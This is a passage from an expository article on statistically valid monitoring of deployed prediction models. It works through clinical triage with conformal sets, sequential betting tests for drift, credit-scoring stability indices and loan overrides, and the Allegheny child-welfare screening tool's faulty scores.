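The difference in disease frequency was one cause of the collapse. Another was that seven of the 24 inputs did not exist in the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. The models also ranked patients at close to chance level, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58. That is odd, because he defined kidney disease in Boston by a formula based on creatinine, which was one of the models' inputs. The two datasets may record some inputs in incompatible ways. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, and the Boston records are a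 demonstration set for software development, so the figures don't indicate how much coverage a hospital would normally lose by adopting another hospital's model.

### Lung cancer: good coverage and dangerous releases

Li and colleagues studied models that predict death within 24 months for patients with lung cancer. The models came from data on 420 patients, 59.8% of whom died within that period. In the new group of 123 patients, 28 (22.8%) did. A triage rule released a patient without review if the prediction set contained only "survives", flagged the patient as urgent if it contained only "dies", and deferred to a clinician if it contained both labels or neither. Flagged and deferred patients both count towards the human-review rate.

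Li and colleagues divided the 123 patients at random into three parts and repeated this 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to correct the scores for the lower death rate, 31 to set the conformal threshold, and 61 to see whom the rule released. Using the same patients for more than one of these steps could have made the results look too good. The correction changed only the model's calibration intercept.

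The study tried a pooled rule, which sets one threshold from all calibration patients, and a classwise rule, which sets a separate threshold for each label. One of its two models used clinical data, and the other used features of the scans.

| Model and rule | Patients sent to review | Deaths released without review | Death rate among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, pooled, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | none released |
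| Clinical, pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Clinical, classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Scans, pooled, uncorrected | 47.8% | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| Scans, pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
| Scans, classwise | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

For the clinical model, the correction cut coverage among patients who died from 100% to 61%. Of 1,000 patients, 228 would die within two years, and the rule would release about 89 of them. No clinician sees a released patient, so these are accepted errors, at a rate of 8.9% of all patients. A hospital that tracked only overall coverage and workload would have recorded an improvement, because overall coverage barely moved, from 91.7% to 91.0%, and the reviewers' work fell by more than half.

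The pooled threshold allows this because more than three quarters of the calibration patients survived, so survivors' scores largely determine it. Before recalibration, the clinical model's risks were so high that the rule could not exclude "dies" for anyone. Lowering all the risks let it exclude "dies" for many patients, including some who did die. The scan model released 41% of the patients who died even without recalibration, so the problem can also arise in other ways. Both models also ranked patients poorly (AUROC 0.69 and 0.62), and the released patients were only moderately safer than the group as a whole.

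The classwise rule protected the patients who died by sending almost everyone to review. To set a threshold at α = 10%, it needs at least nine calibration patients with the event. With eight or fewer, k exceeds the number of scores, so "dies" goes into every set and nobody can be released. A calibration group of 31 contained about seven deaths on average, and 77% of such groups had eight or fewer. Li and colleagues attribute the high review rate to this scarcity. But when they raised the calibration group to 61 patients, the chance of too few deaths fell to 1% and the review rate was still 85%. The weak ranking probably contributes too. For the discharge model, with a 10% readmission rate, a hospital would need about 130 calibration patients to have a 90% chance of at least nine readmissions.

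A triage system therefore needs four readings side by side: overall coverage, coverage among events, the share of events released, and the review rate.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Staff will want to look at these readings often, but an ordinary significance test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm. For a two-sided 5% test on the average of a growing, normally distributed sample, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced looks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps growing.

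In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested an ordinary confidence bound on simulated data whose true average never changed. The bound kept its 10% error rate when they checked it once, but quickly exceeded that rate when they recomputed it as data arrived. Dividing the 10% among the checks restored the guarantee but made the bound much less sensitive, because this correction does not account for successive checks sharing most of their data.

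### A test that is valid at every look

A better solution treats the evidence as a gambler's wealth. The claim under test is that miscoverage, the probability that a set omits the true label, is at most 10%. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim on each labelled case. Let m be 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it did not. After each case,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(m − 0.10))

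where λ is the size of the stake, chosen before the outcome is known. It can be at most 10, since a larger stake could make the wealth negative. The hospital raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100.

With λ = 2, a miss multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a covered case multiplies it by 0.8. Two misses in ten cases leave it at 1.3, whatever their order. Misses in all of the first five cases take it to 172 and raise the alarm.

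If miscoverage is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If many gamblers each start with 1 and stop on reaching 100, their average wealth can never exceed 1. At most 1% of them can reach 100, because a larger share would bring the average above 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however often the hospital checks. This result is Ville's inequality, and it still holds if miscoverage is below 10%, because the gambler then loses on average.

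The speed of detection depends on the stake. If true miscoverage is p, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

g = p · ln(1 + 0.9λ) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − 0.1λ)

per case. The alarm requires a total rise of ln 100 = 4.6, so it takes roughly 4.6/g cases.

| True miscoverage | λ | Average change per case (g) | Cases to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 0.090 | about 51 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.054 | about 85 |
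| 15% | 2 | −0.035 | tends to fail |
| 15% | 0.5 | 0.012 | about 380 |

At 15% miscoverage the claim is false, but a gambler with λ = 2 loses more on the covered cases than the misses win back. That stake gains on average only if miscoverage is above about 18%. No stake detects a small rise quickly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise links a smaller rise in the model's expected loss to a longer detection delay.

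A hospital that doesn't know how large the problem will be can split its starting wealth equally between the two stakes and add the results. The combined bet is still fair, and the total reaches 100 no later than when either bet has multiplied its share by 200. That takes about 59 cases at 25% miscoverage and about 440 at 15%.

The same test works for any yes-or-no failure, so the hospital could use it to check the lung cancer rule only among patients who died. The rule's overall miscoverage was 9%, so a test of overall coverage would have had at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm. Among patients who died, however, 39% had sets that missed the true label. If the hospital bet only on patients who died, a test with λ = 2 would raise an alarm after about 17 deaths, or 76 patients overall.

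### If coverage falls later

These detection times assume that coverage is poor from the first case. If the sets work well at first, the gambler loses money and must win it back. After 100 cases at 10% miscoverage, a typical gambler with λ = 2 has less than a ten-thousandth of the starting wealth. If miscoverage then jumps to 25%, detection takes about 160 more cases instead of 51. If the jump comes after 1,000 cases at 10%, detection takes about 1,140 more.

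One remedy is to start a new test every month and divide the false-alarm budget among the tests. If each of twelve tests raises an alarm at 1,200 instead of 100, the chance of any false alarm is still at most 1%. The next test to start after the jump would need about 79 cases to detect it. The worked monitoring plan later divides a budget among different triggers in the same way.

Change-detection procedures, including cumulative-sum charts, limit how far old good results can delay an alarm, in exchange for a weaker guarantee against false alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that raises a false alarm on average no more than once in c cases, where c is the alarm threshold. A threshold of 100 would allow a false alarm every 100 cases on average, so the paper compares methods at an average of one false alarm per 20,000 cases.

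### What the guarantee assumes

The 1% limit holds if, given everything recorded so far, the next case has at most a 10% chance of a miss. Conformal calibration alone does not guarantee this, because its 10% is an average over all the calibration groups the developer might have drawn. With 100 calibration patients, there is a 45% chance that the resulting threshold has a true miss rate above 10%, even if nothing changes afterwards. The test could then raise an alarm because of an unlucky calibration group, and the alarm would look like one caused by drift.

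*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) avoids this by testing against a miscoverage limit certified from the calibration cases. The paper concerns question answering by language models, but the same statistics apply here. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% target, the method certifies with 98.75% confidence that miscoverage is at most 17.5%. The remaining 1.25% must be added to the false-alarm budget. Against this higher limit, even the best stake needs about 260 cases to detect miscoverage of 25%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the certified limit drops to about 12%, and detection takes about 75 cases.

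The analyst must also fix the stake and the limit before each outcome. When Dubey and Huo deliberately set the limit afterwards, the false-alarm rate rose to 15%, above the allowed 5%.

The proof allows late labels only if the length of the delay is unrelated to whether the set missed. Readmissions violate this condition. A hospital learns of a return on the day it happens, but must wait 30 days to confirm that a patient has not returned. If it entered labels as they arrived, the first month's labels would all be returns. Since the discharge model's sets are more likely to miss returns, the wealth could rise sharply without any decline in coverage. The hospital should instead enter every patient's label 30 days after discharge, in order of discharge.

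### Testing for harm or for any change

Applying such tests to a deployed model's errors goes back to Podkopaev and Ramdas. Their general method computes an upper bound on the model's error rate before launch and a lower bound on its error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, so it does not need a fixed limit like 10%. The lower bound stays valid no matter how often it is checked. For a model whose error rate drifts, they use a bound on the average error since launch, because their betting bounds require a constant rate. This average also reacts slowly to a late change. If miscoverage rises from 10% to 25% after 1,000 cases, the average is only 15% after another 500.

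Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted a monitor that ignores harmless shifts. In one experiment they added fog to photographs and tracked the coverage of prediction sets, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Only the heaviest of three fog levels consistently reduced coverage by more than that.

Conformal test martingales, an older family of betting tests, check for any departure from exchangeability. They rank each new case's score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler cannot expect to profit by betting on high or low ranks. These tests can detect changes quickly, but they also respond to harmless ones. Dubey and Huo altered scores in three ways that did not affect any of the misses, and a conformal test martingale raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs. Their own test of misses raised an alarm in 0.3%.

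Prinster and colleagues reduce this problem with weights. If more young patients arrive, their method gives young calibration patients more weight, so the ranks stay even as long as the relation between inputs and outcomes holds. When they shifted the inputs in medical expenditure data in a way that increased coverage, the unweighted test raised a needless alarm and the weighted one did not. They also run a second test on the inputs alone. If both tests raise alarms, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the main test does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. Comparing the two tests helps the hospital avoid recalibrating for the wrong kind of shift.

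In their comparison on three datasets, the weighted tests detected harmful changes after 116 to 190 cases on average, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. This is partly because the weighted tests check for a change, while the other method checks whether the error rate has passed a limit. Evidence of a change usually accumulates faster, and the second method must also allow for uncertainty about the pre-launch error rate. A review trigger about patient harm should still use misses, since an alarm then means that patients are getting worse predictions.

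### The case for valid monitoring, and two objections

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should monitor clinical models using tests with stated error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. Clinicians often check performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so a decline may harm patients before anyone notices it. Dolin and colleagues propose that the hospital set the largest acceptable loss of performance in advance and test whether the actual loss exceeds it, so that others can reproduce the decision to intervene. Many of the tests they list, such as the t-test, are designed for a single comparison, so a hospital that ran them every day would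 need to correct for repeated testing.

Dolin and colleagues also describe two obstacles, one of which is dependence between cases. They call exchangeability fragile in healthcare, where cases are correlated over time, within sites and through shared treatments. This also affects their own tests, which assume independent cases within each period. Dependence can also break the betting test's limit on false alarms. Suppose each patient contributes five cases in a row, and the sets miss either all five or none, with miscoverage still 10% overall. The first patient then has a 10% chance of producing five misses and an immediate alarm, which is ten times the promised limit. The hospital can avoid this by treating each patient as one case and setting m to the share of that patient's sets that missed. Grouping by patient does not remove correlations across a whole ward, such as those from a shared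 laboratory fault.

Dolin and colleagues also object that conformal methods warn only after the sets have grown. For four of the five models in the kidney study, the average set became smaller as coverage collapsed, so a monitor triggered by larger sets would have missed the failure.

The other obstacle is the cost of labels. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to establish the true label, the 380 cases required to detect 15% miscoverage take 95 hours. A hospital can label a random sample of cases, as long as it chooses them before anyone knows the outcomes, but detection then takes longer in calendar time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones, which a second model supplies. In its simplest form, their estimate is

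error rate = synthetic rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate − synthetic rate) on labelled cases

Suppose the synthetic labels put miscoverage at 12% among 1,000 unlabelled patients. Among 50 patients with true labels, the synthetic labels give 14% and the true labels give 20%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%. This estimate is right on average even if the synthetic labels are poor. Zhang and colleagues prove that their test also keeps its false-alarm guarantee in that case. However, poor synthetic labels save little work, because the correction then depends almost entirely on the few true labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images, language models and telecommunications, so its savings on clinical labels are unknown.

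## Lending: late outcomes, shift indicators and records of overrides

A lender knows an applicant's inputs, score and decision on the day of the application, but learns much later whether the borrower repays. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, put the wait at up to 18 to 24 months in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), compared with 30 days for readmissions.

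The OCC divided a bank's monitoring reports in the same way. Front-end reports compare current applicants and their scores with the data used to build the model, and can give early warning of a decline. Back-end reports track delinquencies, losses and the results of overrides, which can be measured only after the loans have aged.

### The population stability index

The most common front-end measure in lending is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants now in each score band, a, with the share in a reference period, r:

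PSI = Σ (a − r) · ln(a / r)

The index is 0 if no share has changed, and each changed share adds to it. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes it as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

Suppose a lender split its original applicants into five equal bands and now finds this:

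| Score band | Reference share | Current share | Added to PSI | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 12% |
| Low | 20% | 24% | 0.007 | 7% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| High | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 2% |
| Highest | 20% | 11% | 0.054 | 1% |

The PSI is 0.116. If the default rates in the last column still hold, the expected default rate across all applicants has risen from 5.2% to 6.5%. In that case, the model is as accurate about each applicant as before, but the applicants are riskier. The PSI measures the size of a shift, but not whether it raises or lowers the expected default rate. If the current shares ran in the opposite order, with 11% in the lowest band and 30% in the highest, the PSI would again be 0.116, but the expected default rate would have fallen to about 4%.

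The logarithm makes small bands a problem. A band that grows from 0.1% to 5% of applicants adds 0.19 to the index, and an empty band makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single band can dominate the total, although in its example, an income bracket whose share of bad borrowers rises from 0.1% to 0.5% would add only 0.006. The paper discusses the Jensen–Shannon divergence as an alternative, which cannot exceed ln 2 but is less sensitive to shifts.

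### The limits of 0.10 and 0.25

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and above 0.25 calls for action. Statisticians sometimes call the two limits the Lewis constants, after an early writer on credit scoring. The limits are a rule of thumb and vary in practice. *Metric Hub*, for example, puts the upper limit at 0.2. *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, by Yurdakul and Naranjo, points out that banks use the limits without reference to error rates.

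Those error rates are easy to approximate. For small changes, (a − r) · ln(a/r) is close to (a − r)²/r, which is the term that Pearson's chi-square test adds up. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is very large, the number of current applicants n times the PSI therefore follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. For five bands, a monthly check would behave as follows:

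| Applicants per month | False-alarm rate at 0.10 | False-alarm rate at 0.25 | Limit for a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 1.4% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 4% | under 0.01% | 0.095 |
| 200 | 0.05% | practically 0 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0009 |

The number of bands matters as much. With 100 applicants, using ten bands instead of five raises the false-alarm rate at a limit of 0.10 from 4% to about 35%. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) likewise reports that the correct limit falls as the sample grows and generally rises with the number of bands.

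For a lender with 10,000 applicants a month, by contrast, a limit of 0.0009 would raise an alarm over shifts too small to affect anyone's decisions. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) proposes a chi-square measure whose limits depend on the sample size, the number of categories and how much shift the lender will tolerate. That tolerance is a business decision, which the lender has to make before launch if the limit is to serve as a review trigger.

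Chance can also hide a real shift. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) changed one attribute of the applicants enough to give a PSI of about 0.25, then drew 1,000 samples. Their average PSI was 0.256, but 27.5% of the samples fell below 0.25. A trigger set at 0.25 would miss such a shift in more than a quarter of months.

### Two-sample tests

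A two-sample test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, the two lowest bands hold 54% of current applicants, compared with 40% before, so the gap is at least 14 percentage points. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a very large reference sample, the test flags a shift when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of current applicants. That threshold is 13.6 points for 100 applicants and 1.4 points for 10,000, so at a large bank the test flags trivial shifts, as a very low PSI limit would.

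Testing many inputs separately causes more false alarms. A lender that tests 52 inputs every month at the 5% level should expect two or three alarms a month even when nothing has changed. The lender can instead train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, then test it on applications it wasn't trained on. If the population is the same, the classifier will do no better than chance. This method also detects changes in how inputs combine, such as high incomes appearing alongside short job histories, which separate tests would miss.

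### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

None of these measures gives the lender an error rate. The lender can use confidence-based performance estimation to estimate one without waiting for labels. If the model is calibrated, the expected default rate among approved applicants is the average of their predicted probabilities of default.

The method still works when the mix of applicants changes, provided the model is calibrated for each kind of applicant, but it fails when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The table shows 1,000 approved loans in three situations. In the third, a recession has doubled every borrower's odds of default, but their applications look the same.

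| Situation | Loans scored 2% | Loans scored 5% | Loans scored 10% | Estimated default rate | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 600 | 300 | 100 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Riskier applicants | 400 | 300 | 300 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Recession | 600 | 300 | 100 | 3.7% | 7.0% |

The estimate depends only on the scores, which depend only on the inputs. If the inputs have not changed, the estimate can't change either, whatever happens to repayment. Any other formula that uses only the inputs and scores would also give the same answer with or without the recession. Recalibrating the model first doesn't solve the problem, because the latest complete outcomes may be two years old. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes the difficulty as circular because the method relies on calibration, which is lost when repayment changes but the inputs don't.

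### Seven substitutes for a late label

Solozobov sorts the available substitutes into seven categories. The examples here apply them to lending.

| Category | Example in lending | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | PSI of the scores | Changes in repayment that leave the scores alone |
| Input drift | PSI of income or job history | The same, and it also reacts to harmless changes |
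| Model confidence | Confidence-based default rate | The model stays confident when the relation changes |
| Disagreement between models | A second model scores the same applicants | Changes that affect both models alike |
| Operational signals | Override, complaint and manual-review rates | They arrive late, and changes in policy or staffing also move them |
| Early outcomes | Missed payments in the first months | Early cases may be untypical, or trouble may start to show sooner or later than before |
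| Substitute labels | Alerts from outside data | Errors in the substitute |

Solozobov rates score distribution and input drift as strong for detecting changes in inputs and useless for detecting changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The last four categories are rated "moderate" for detecting changes in that relation. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the rating for disagreement between models looks too generous. Two fixed models will disagree as often as before if their inputs haven't changed. Comparing them can reveal a changed relation only if the lender has trained the second model on newer outcomes.

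Early outcomes are more promising for lenders because they depend on what borrowers do. Suppose that in past groups of loans, 1% of borrowers had missed a payment by the third month and 4% had defaulted by the 24th. If 80 borrowers in a new group of 5,000 miss a payment by the third month, instead of the expected 50, chance is an unlikely explanation. If defaults rise in the same proportion, the default rate will be 6.4%. That estimate will be too high if borrowers have only started to miss payments earlier, but the lender has a reason to investigate 21 months before the final count.

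Solozobov tested only the first three categories, and used data on card fraud instead of credit. The data covered 182 days and 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A logistic regression trained on the first 30 days scored the payments in five later periods, which Solozobov altered in three ways. A composite score combined the indicators with the age and completeness of the labels. An alteration counted as detected if this score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the unaltered data.

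| Alteration | Periods in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in inputs, with some labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The last result follows from the design, since none of the three indicators uses labels. It illustrates the blind spot but doesn't measure how often such changes occur. The perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look, because a real lender has no unaltered copy of the same month for comparison. Solozobov also set a fixed limit of 0.5 for the composite score. The score fell below this limit in the second period with noisy inputs and in the third with noise and flipped labels. It also did so in the fourth period with no alteration, because the labels had become old and incomplete. Solozobov advises checking true labels at intervals shorter than the longest gap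 in evidence the organisation can tolerate.

### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so the lender never gets a label showing whether the refusal was a mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. As a result, the lender can discover a mistaken refusal by the model only if staff override it and make the loan, and a mistaken approval only if they let it stand.

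Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and the model recommends approving those who score above a cut-off. Loan officers refuse some applicants above the cut-off (high-side overrides) and approve some below it (low-side overrides).

| Decision | Score above cut-off | Score below cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6,650, of whom 266 default | 150, of whom 9 default |
| Refused | 350, outcome unknown | 2,850, outcome unknown |

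The OCC recommended calculating a separate rate for each kind of override, as a share of the applicants on that side of the cut-off. Here the officers refused 350 of the 7,000 applicants above the cut-off (the high-side rate) and approved 150 of the 3,000 below it (the low-side rate), so both rates are 5%. If they had instead refused 50 applicants above the cut-off and approved 450 below it, the overall override rate would still be 5%, but the high-side rate would be 0.7% and the low-side rate 15%. The bank would be taking much more risk, because it would be approving three times as many applicants below the cut-off.

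The lender also can't calculate the exact rate of accepted errors from the table. In 266 cases, or 2.7% of all applicants, the model recommended approval, the officer agreed and the borrower defaulted. Some of the 2,850 people refused on the model's advice would have repaid, but the lender can't observe how many, so the accepted-error rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 31.2%. If the people below the cut-off have a 15% risk of default, about 2,420 of the 2,850 would have repaid. Refusing them may still be good policy, because the interest from five or six good loans may not cover one default. It therefore makes more sense to compare the default rates of groups than to count individual wrong refusals.

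The 150 low-side overrides are the lender's only direct evidence about people below the cut-off. If management banned these overrides, the model's mistaken refusals would continue but disappear from the records.

Lenders traditionally fill in the missing outcomes by reject inference, which means assuming how refused applicants would have behaved. According to *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's credit-card examination manual, a sample for building a model normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Reject inference may help lenders build a model, but they cannot use it to check one. If the analyst infers the missing outcomes from the model's own scores, the model will appear to be right.

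A better check is to approve a random sample of applicants below the cut-off. The FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to people merely to improve a model, but BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, an undated trade summary, reports that some high-volume lenders have briefly approved everyone, giving low credit limits to those they would otherwise have refused. If 300 such borrowers default at a rate of 15% and each default costs $500, the test costs $22,500 before interest income and measures the default rate to within about four percentage points. The low limits complicate the result, because the size of a credit line affects how people repay.

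### What later default rates show about overrides

Nine of the 150 low-side overrides defaulted, a rate of 6%. The bank should compare this with the rate the model predicted for these applicants, say 15%, and with the highest rate at which such loans still make money. The 4% default rate above the cut-off is not a suitable benchmark, because even well-chosen overrides go to applicants with lower scores.

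At the predicted rate, 22 or 23 of the 150 would have defaulted, so nine defaults is clearly better than predicted. Either the officers picked the safer applicants or the model overstates risk below the cut-off. The bank could separate these explanations by approving a random sample of applicants below the cut-off. A default rate of 15% in that sample would mean the officers are choosing well, while 6% would mean the model is too pessimistic. With only 150 loans, the 95% interval for the overrides' default rate runs from about 3% to 11%, so if the break-even rate is 10%, the bank can't yet be sure that the overrides are profitable.

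The recorded reasons for overrides also help. The OCC distinguished three types of override. Policy overrides follow a special rule, informational overrides use facts the model lacks, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank, and intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". If informational overrides do well, the bank may want to add the missing fact to the model. If loans approved through intuitive overrides default at 20%, the bank has a good reason to stop those overrides.

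The default rate for high-side overrides can't be observed, because those applicants were refused loans, and indirect estimates are fragile. Suppose the model predicted that 4.5% of the 7,000 applicants above the cut-off would default, or 315 people. If 266 of the approved applicants defaulted, the 350 refused applicants would have accounted for the other 49. That is a rate of 14%, so the officers appear to have refused the right people. But if the true average risk was 4.0%, the refused applicants would have produced only 14 defaults, a rate of 4%. This is the same rate as among the approved applicants, so the officers would have done no better than refusing people at random. A calibration error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to overturn the conclusion. To measure the rate directly, the bank would have to approve a random share of the applicants its officers want to refuse.

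### US bank supervisors on overrides

American supervisors have interpreted high override rates in two different ways. The older texts treat them mainly as a failure of discipline. The FDIC chapter calls a high volume of overrides "equivalent to having no cut-off score". In 1997 the OCC told banks to set a maximum rate, track every override by reason and phase out those that did not prove effective. Both agencies accepted that the rate might rise while staff got used to a new system.

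Some banks sent applicants with scores in a middle range, for example 190 to 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override figures. The OCC also wanted banks to use the upper score as the cutoff, so an approval at 200 would count as a low-side override.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued jointly with the OCC in 2011, shifted attention to the model. In the text that the FDIC later adopted, overrides indicate that a model is not performing as intended or has limitations. If the override rate is high, or if overrides consistently improve performance, the model often needs revision or redevelopment. If a bank's low-side overrides default at 6% instead of the predicted 15%, they have improved on the model in the way the 2011 guidance describes, whereas a rate of 20% would support the older concern about discipline. Only low-side overrides produce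 repayment records that can show an improvement, so this test could miss a model that wrongly approves people whom the officers then refuse.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including its definitions of high-side and low-side override rates.

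The new guidance doesn't mention overrides. Monitoring is meant to check whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients, data or markets. Banks compare outputs with real outcomes, and persistent deviations beyond a bank's own thresholds may warrant adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. How often a bank monitors a model depends on the model, the data and how much the model matters, whereas the 2011 text called for a review at least once a year. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary credit classifiers but excludes generative and agentic AI.

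The guidance also creates no enforceable standard. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. One legal reason to keep override records is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the rescission does not affect. The 1997 bulletin explained that examiners looked for discrimination in overrides by comparing applicants whom officers had approved despite low scores with refused applicants from protected groups who had scored about as well. A bank can make the same comparison on the day of the decisions, before it knows whether any borrower will default.

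## Child-welfare screening: how staff responded to wrong scores

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score at its child-welfare hotline, but a software fault displayed the wrong score for some families. Researchers later recalculated the scores and checked how far staff had followed the wrong ones. This comparison was quicker than judging whether bank staff were right to override a credit model, which requires waiting for the loans to age.

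### The tool and its "mandatory" flag

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to screen the report in, which sends a social worker to the family, or to screen it out. The screener has the caller's account and access to county records on the children and adults involved, including earlier reports and criminal history. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses the hundreds of items in these records into one score from 1 to 20.

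*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two models in the first version of the screening tool. One estimated the probability that the county would place a child outside the home, and the other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. The software converted each probability into a rank from 1 to 20, with each rank covering 5% of cases. The screener saw only the highest rank across both models and all the children in the report.

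If any child's placement rank was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could screen it out only with a supervisor's approval. The rule did not cover decisions to investigate a family with a low score.

The county still uses the tool, but the research on the fault concerns the first version. A second version followed in December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019). The county's current description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the score estimates the likelihood of harm to a child within two years. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

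### Displayed and recalculated scores

Some scores were wrong because the live database queries returned zero for counts and yes-or-no items that should have had other values. The calculation could therefore miss a family's earlier contact with the agency. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated each score from stored data and compared it with the displayed one. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports on families already under investigation. Screeners had a real choice in the remaining 11,802 reports.

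The paper gives no single figure for the share of wrong scores, but most displayed scores were equal or very close to the recalculated ones. Even so, a small error near the limit of 18 can add or remove a flag.

| Reports after launch | Screened in |
|---|---|
| Flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Flagged, but recalculated placement rank below 18 | 57% |
| Recalculated placement rank 18 or more, flagged or not | 71% |
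| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many flags were wrong. Among reports that deserved a flag, the screen-in rate barely varied with the displayed score. If it was 71% for correctly flagged reports too, about 36% of all flags must have been wrong to bring the overall rate down to 66%. Because the rates are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 29% to 43%, and it would also change if the true rate for correctly flagged reports was not 71%.

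Screeners were less likely to follow a flag when it was wrong, even though rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Even when the displayed placement rank was more than 12 points too low, they investigated reports that should have been flagged about as often as when the flag appeared. When scores were too high, they clearly investigated less often only in the top band.

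### What the comparison cannot show

The screeners may not have noticed any errors, since a screener who ignored the score and read the records would also have made decisions that matched the recalculated score better than the displayed one. Screeners did not ignore the tool entirely, because the screen-in rate for reports that deserved a flag rose from 58% before launch to 71% after it, while the rate for all reports stayed near 45%. But the flag cannot explain all of that rise if screeners investigated the unflagged reports among these just as often as the flagged ones. The launch may also have led them to read the records more closely.

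The recalculated score is also only a model's estimate. The next stage, where a social worker decides whether to open a case, provides some evidence that the screeners' choices were sound. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. Social workers made no such decision about families the screeners turned away.

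Recalculating scores later creates another problem because the records change as a case develops, for instance when the agency identifies a different adult as the perpetrator. A screener's decision to investigate could therefore raise the recalculated score and make the original look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have mattered less than the database fault.

They suggest that the screeners coped because they could still see the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. If experience protects against wrong scores, a hotline with high staff turnover may lose that protection as senior staff leave,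 even if the tool stays the same.

### Overrides and racial disparities

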